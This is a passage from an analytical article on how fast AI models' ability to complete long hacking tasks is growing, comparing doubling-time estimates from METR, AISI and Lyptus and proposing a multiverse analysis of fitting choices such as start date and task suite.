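With so few models, this gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.9 to 7.0 months. Lyptus's figure of 9.8 months for the period since 2019 is well outside that range. The interval accounts only for the models' scatter around the line, and differences in how the studies treat tasks and early models evidently matter more. A high R² is therefore poor evidence that another study would find the same pace.

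A steeper slope is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. According to Clark, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were above both of Lyptus's trend lines. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then above both of AISI's trend lines, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data changed AISI's estimate of the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months.

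By December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A step change can be urgent for defenders even if progress later returns to its previous rate. Testing later models under the same conditions can show whether it does. Scores that run parallel to the old trend line but above it indicate a jump, while scores that rise further and further above it indicate faster progress.

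The evidence supports the view that progress has been faster since about 2024, at least in the length of hacking tasks. It is much weaker on the size of the change, because the early estimates rely on few models and uncertain task lengths. The change in AISI's estimate from 8 months to 4.7 does not show that progress sped up during the three months between the two estimates.

### Refitting under every reasonable choice

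An analyst can guard against a misleading slope by fitting the trend under every reasonable combination of choices and publishing all the results. Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis. Applied to the two invented series, with two start dates and three ways to treat the last model, it gives these doubling times in months:

| Treatment of the last model | A, from first model | A, from second | B, from first model | B, from second |
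|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.9 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Left out | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Measured again | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

"Measured again" means measured with the old budget in series A and with a longer suite in series B. In both series, the result depends most on how the last model is treated. In A, leaving that model out lengthens the doubling time by a factor of 1.5 or 1.9, while moving the start date changes it by a factor of at most 1.2. A reader who saw the whole table would know to ask about that model's test conditions before concluding that progress had accelerated.

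For a real series, the analyst might try two reliability levels, three start dates, two sets of tasks, two curve-fitting methods and three treatments of models near the ceiling. That makes 72 fits, all of which can reuse the same test results. To measure how much a choice matters, the analyst varies it while holding the others fixed, divides the longest resulting doubling time by the shortest, and averages that ratio over all combinations of the other choices. The choice with the largest average ratio has the most influence.

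Published figures give a partial ranking, although each comes from a single comparison:

| Choice | Doubling times | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Start date, METR's new suite | 196.5 days from 2019; 88.6 from 2024 | 2.2 |
| Start date, Lyptus | 9.8 months from 2019; 5.7 from 2024 | 1.7 |
| Task suite, METR since 2023 | 165.3 days on the old suite; 130.8 on the new | 1.3 |
| One model left out, AISI | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 1.2 |
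| Mythos Preview in or out, METR's data | 4.0 or 4.2 months | 1.05 |
| 50% or 80% reliability, AISI in November 2025 | 8 months for both | 1.0 |

The start date has the largest effect on the doubling time. A doubling time reported without its start date is therefore close to meaningless, and an analyst should never treat the difference between two doubling times with different start dates as a change in the rate of progress between their publication dates. The acceleration may still be real, since a later start should give a shorter doubling time if progress sped up.

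The spread of results is not a confidence interval, because some combinations of choices are more plausible than others and all of them reuse the same data. If 60 of 72 fits show an acceleration, that does not mean the probability of an acceleration is 60/72. The analyst should also fix the list of reasonable choices before seeing the results, since they could otherwise make any trend look uncertain by adding weak alternatives, or solid by removing inconvenient ones.

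Newer models gain more from larger budgets, so every fit to AISI's capped results could miss an acceleration in the best ability anyone can elicit. Refitting those results cannot correct such an error, and only new runs can test for it. The most useful runs would give a few older and newer models the same larger budget on tasks long enough for all of them to fail sometimes.

Outsiders can do much of the rest, because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, including results from both suites, and Lyptus has released its data too. A tester that keeps its tasks private can still publish each task's length and whether each model succeeded at it.
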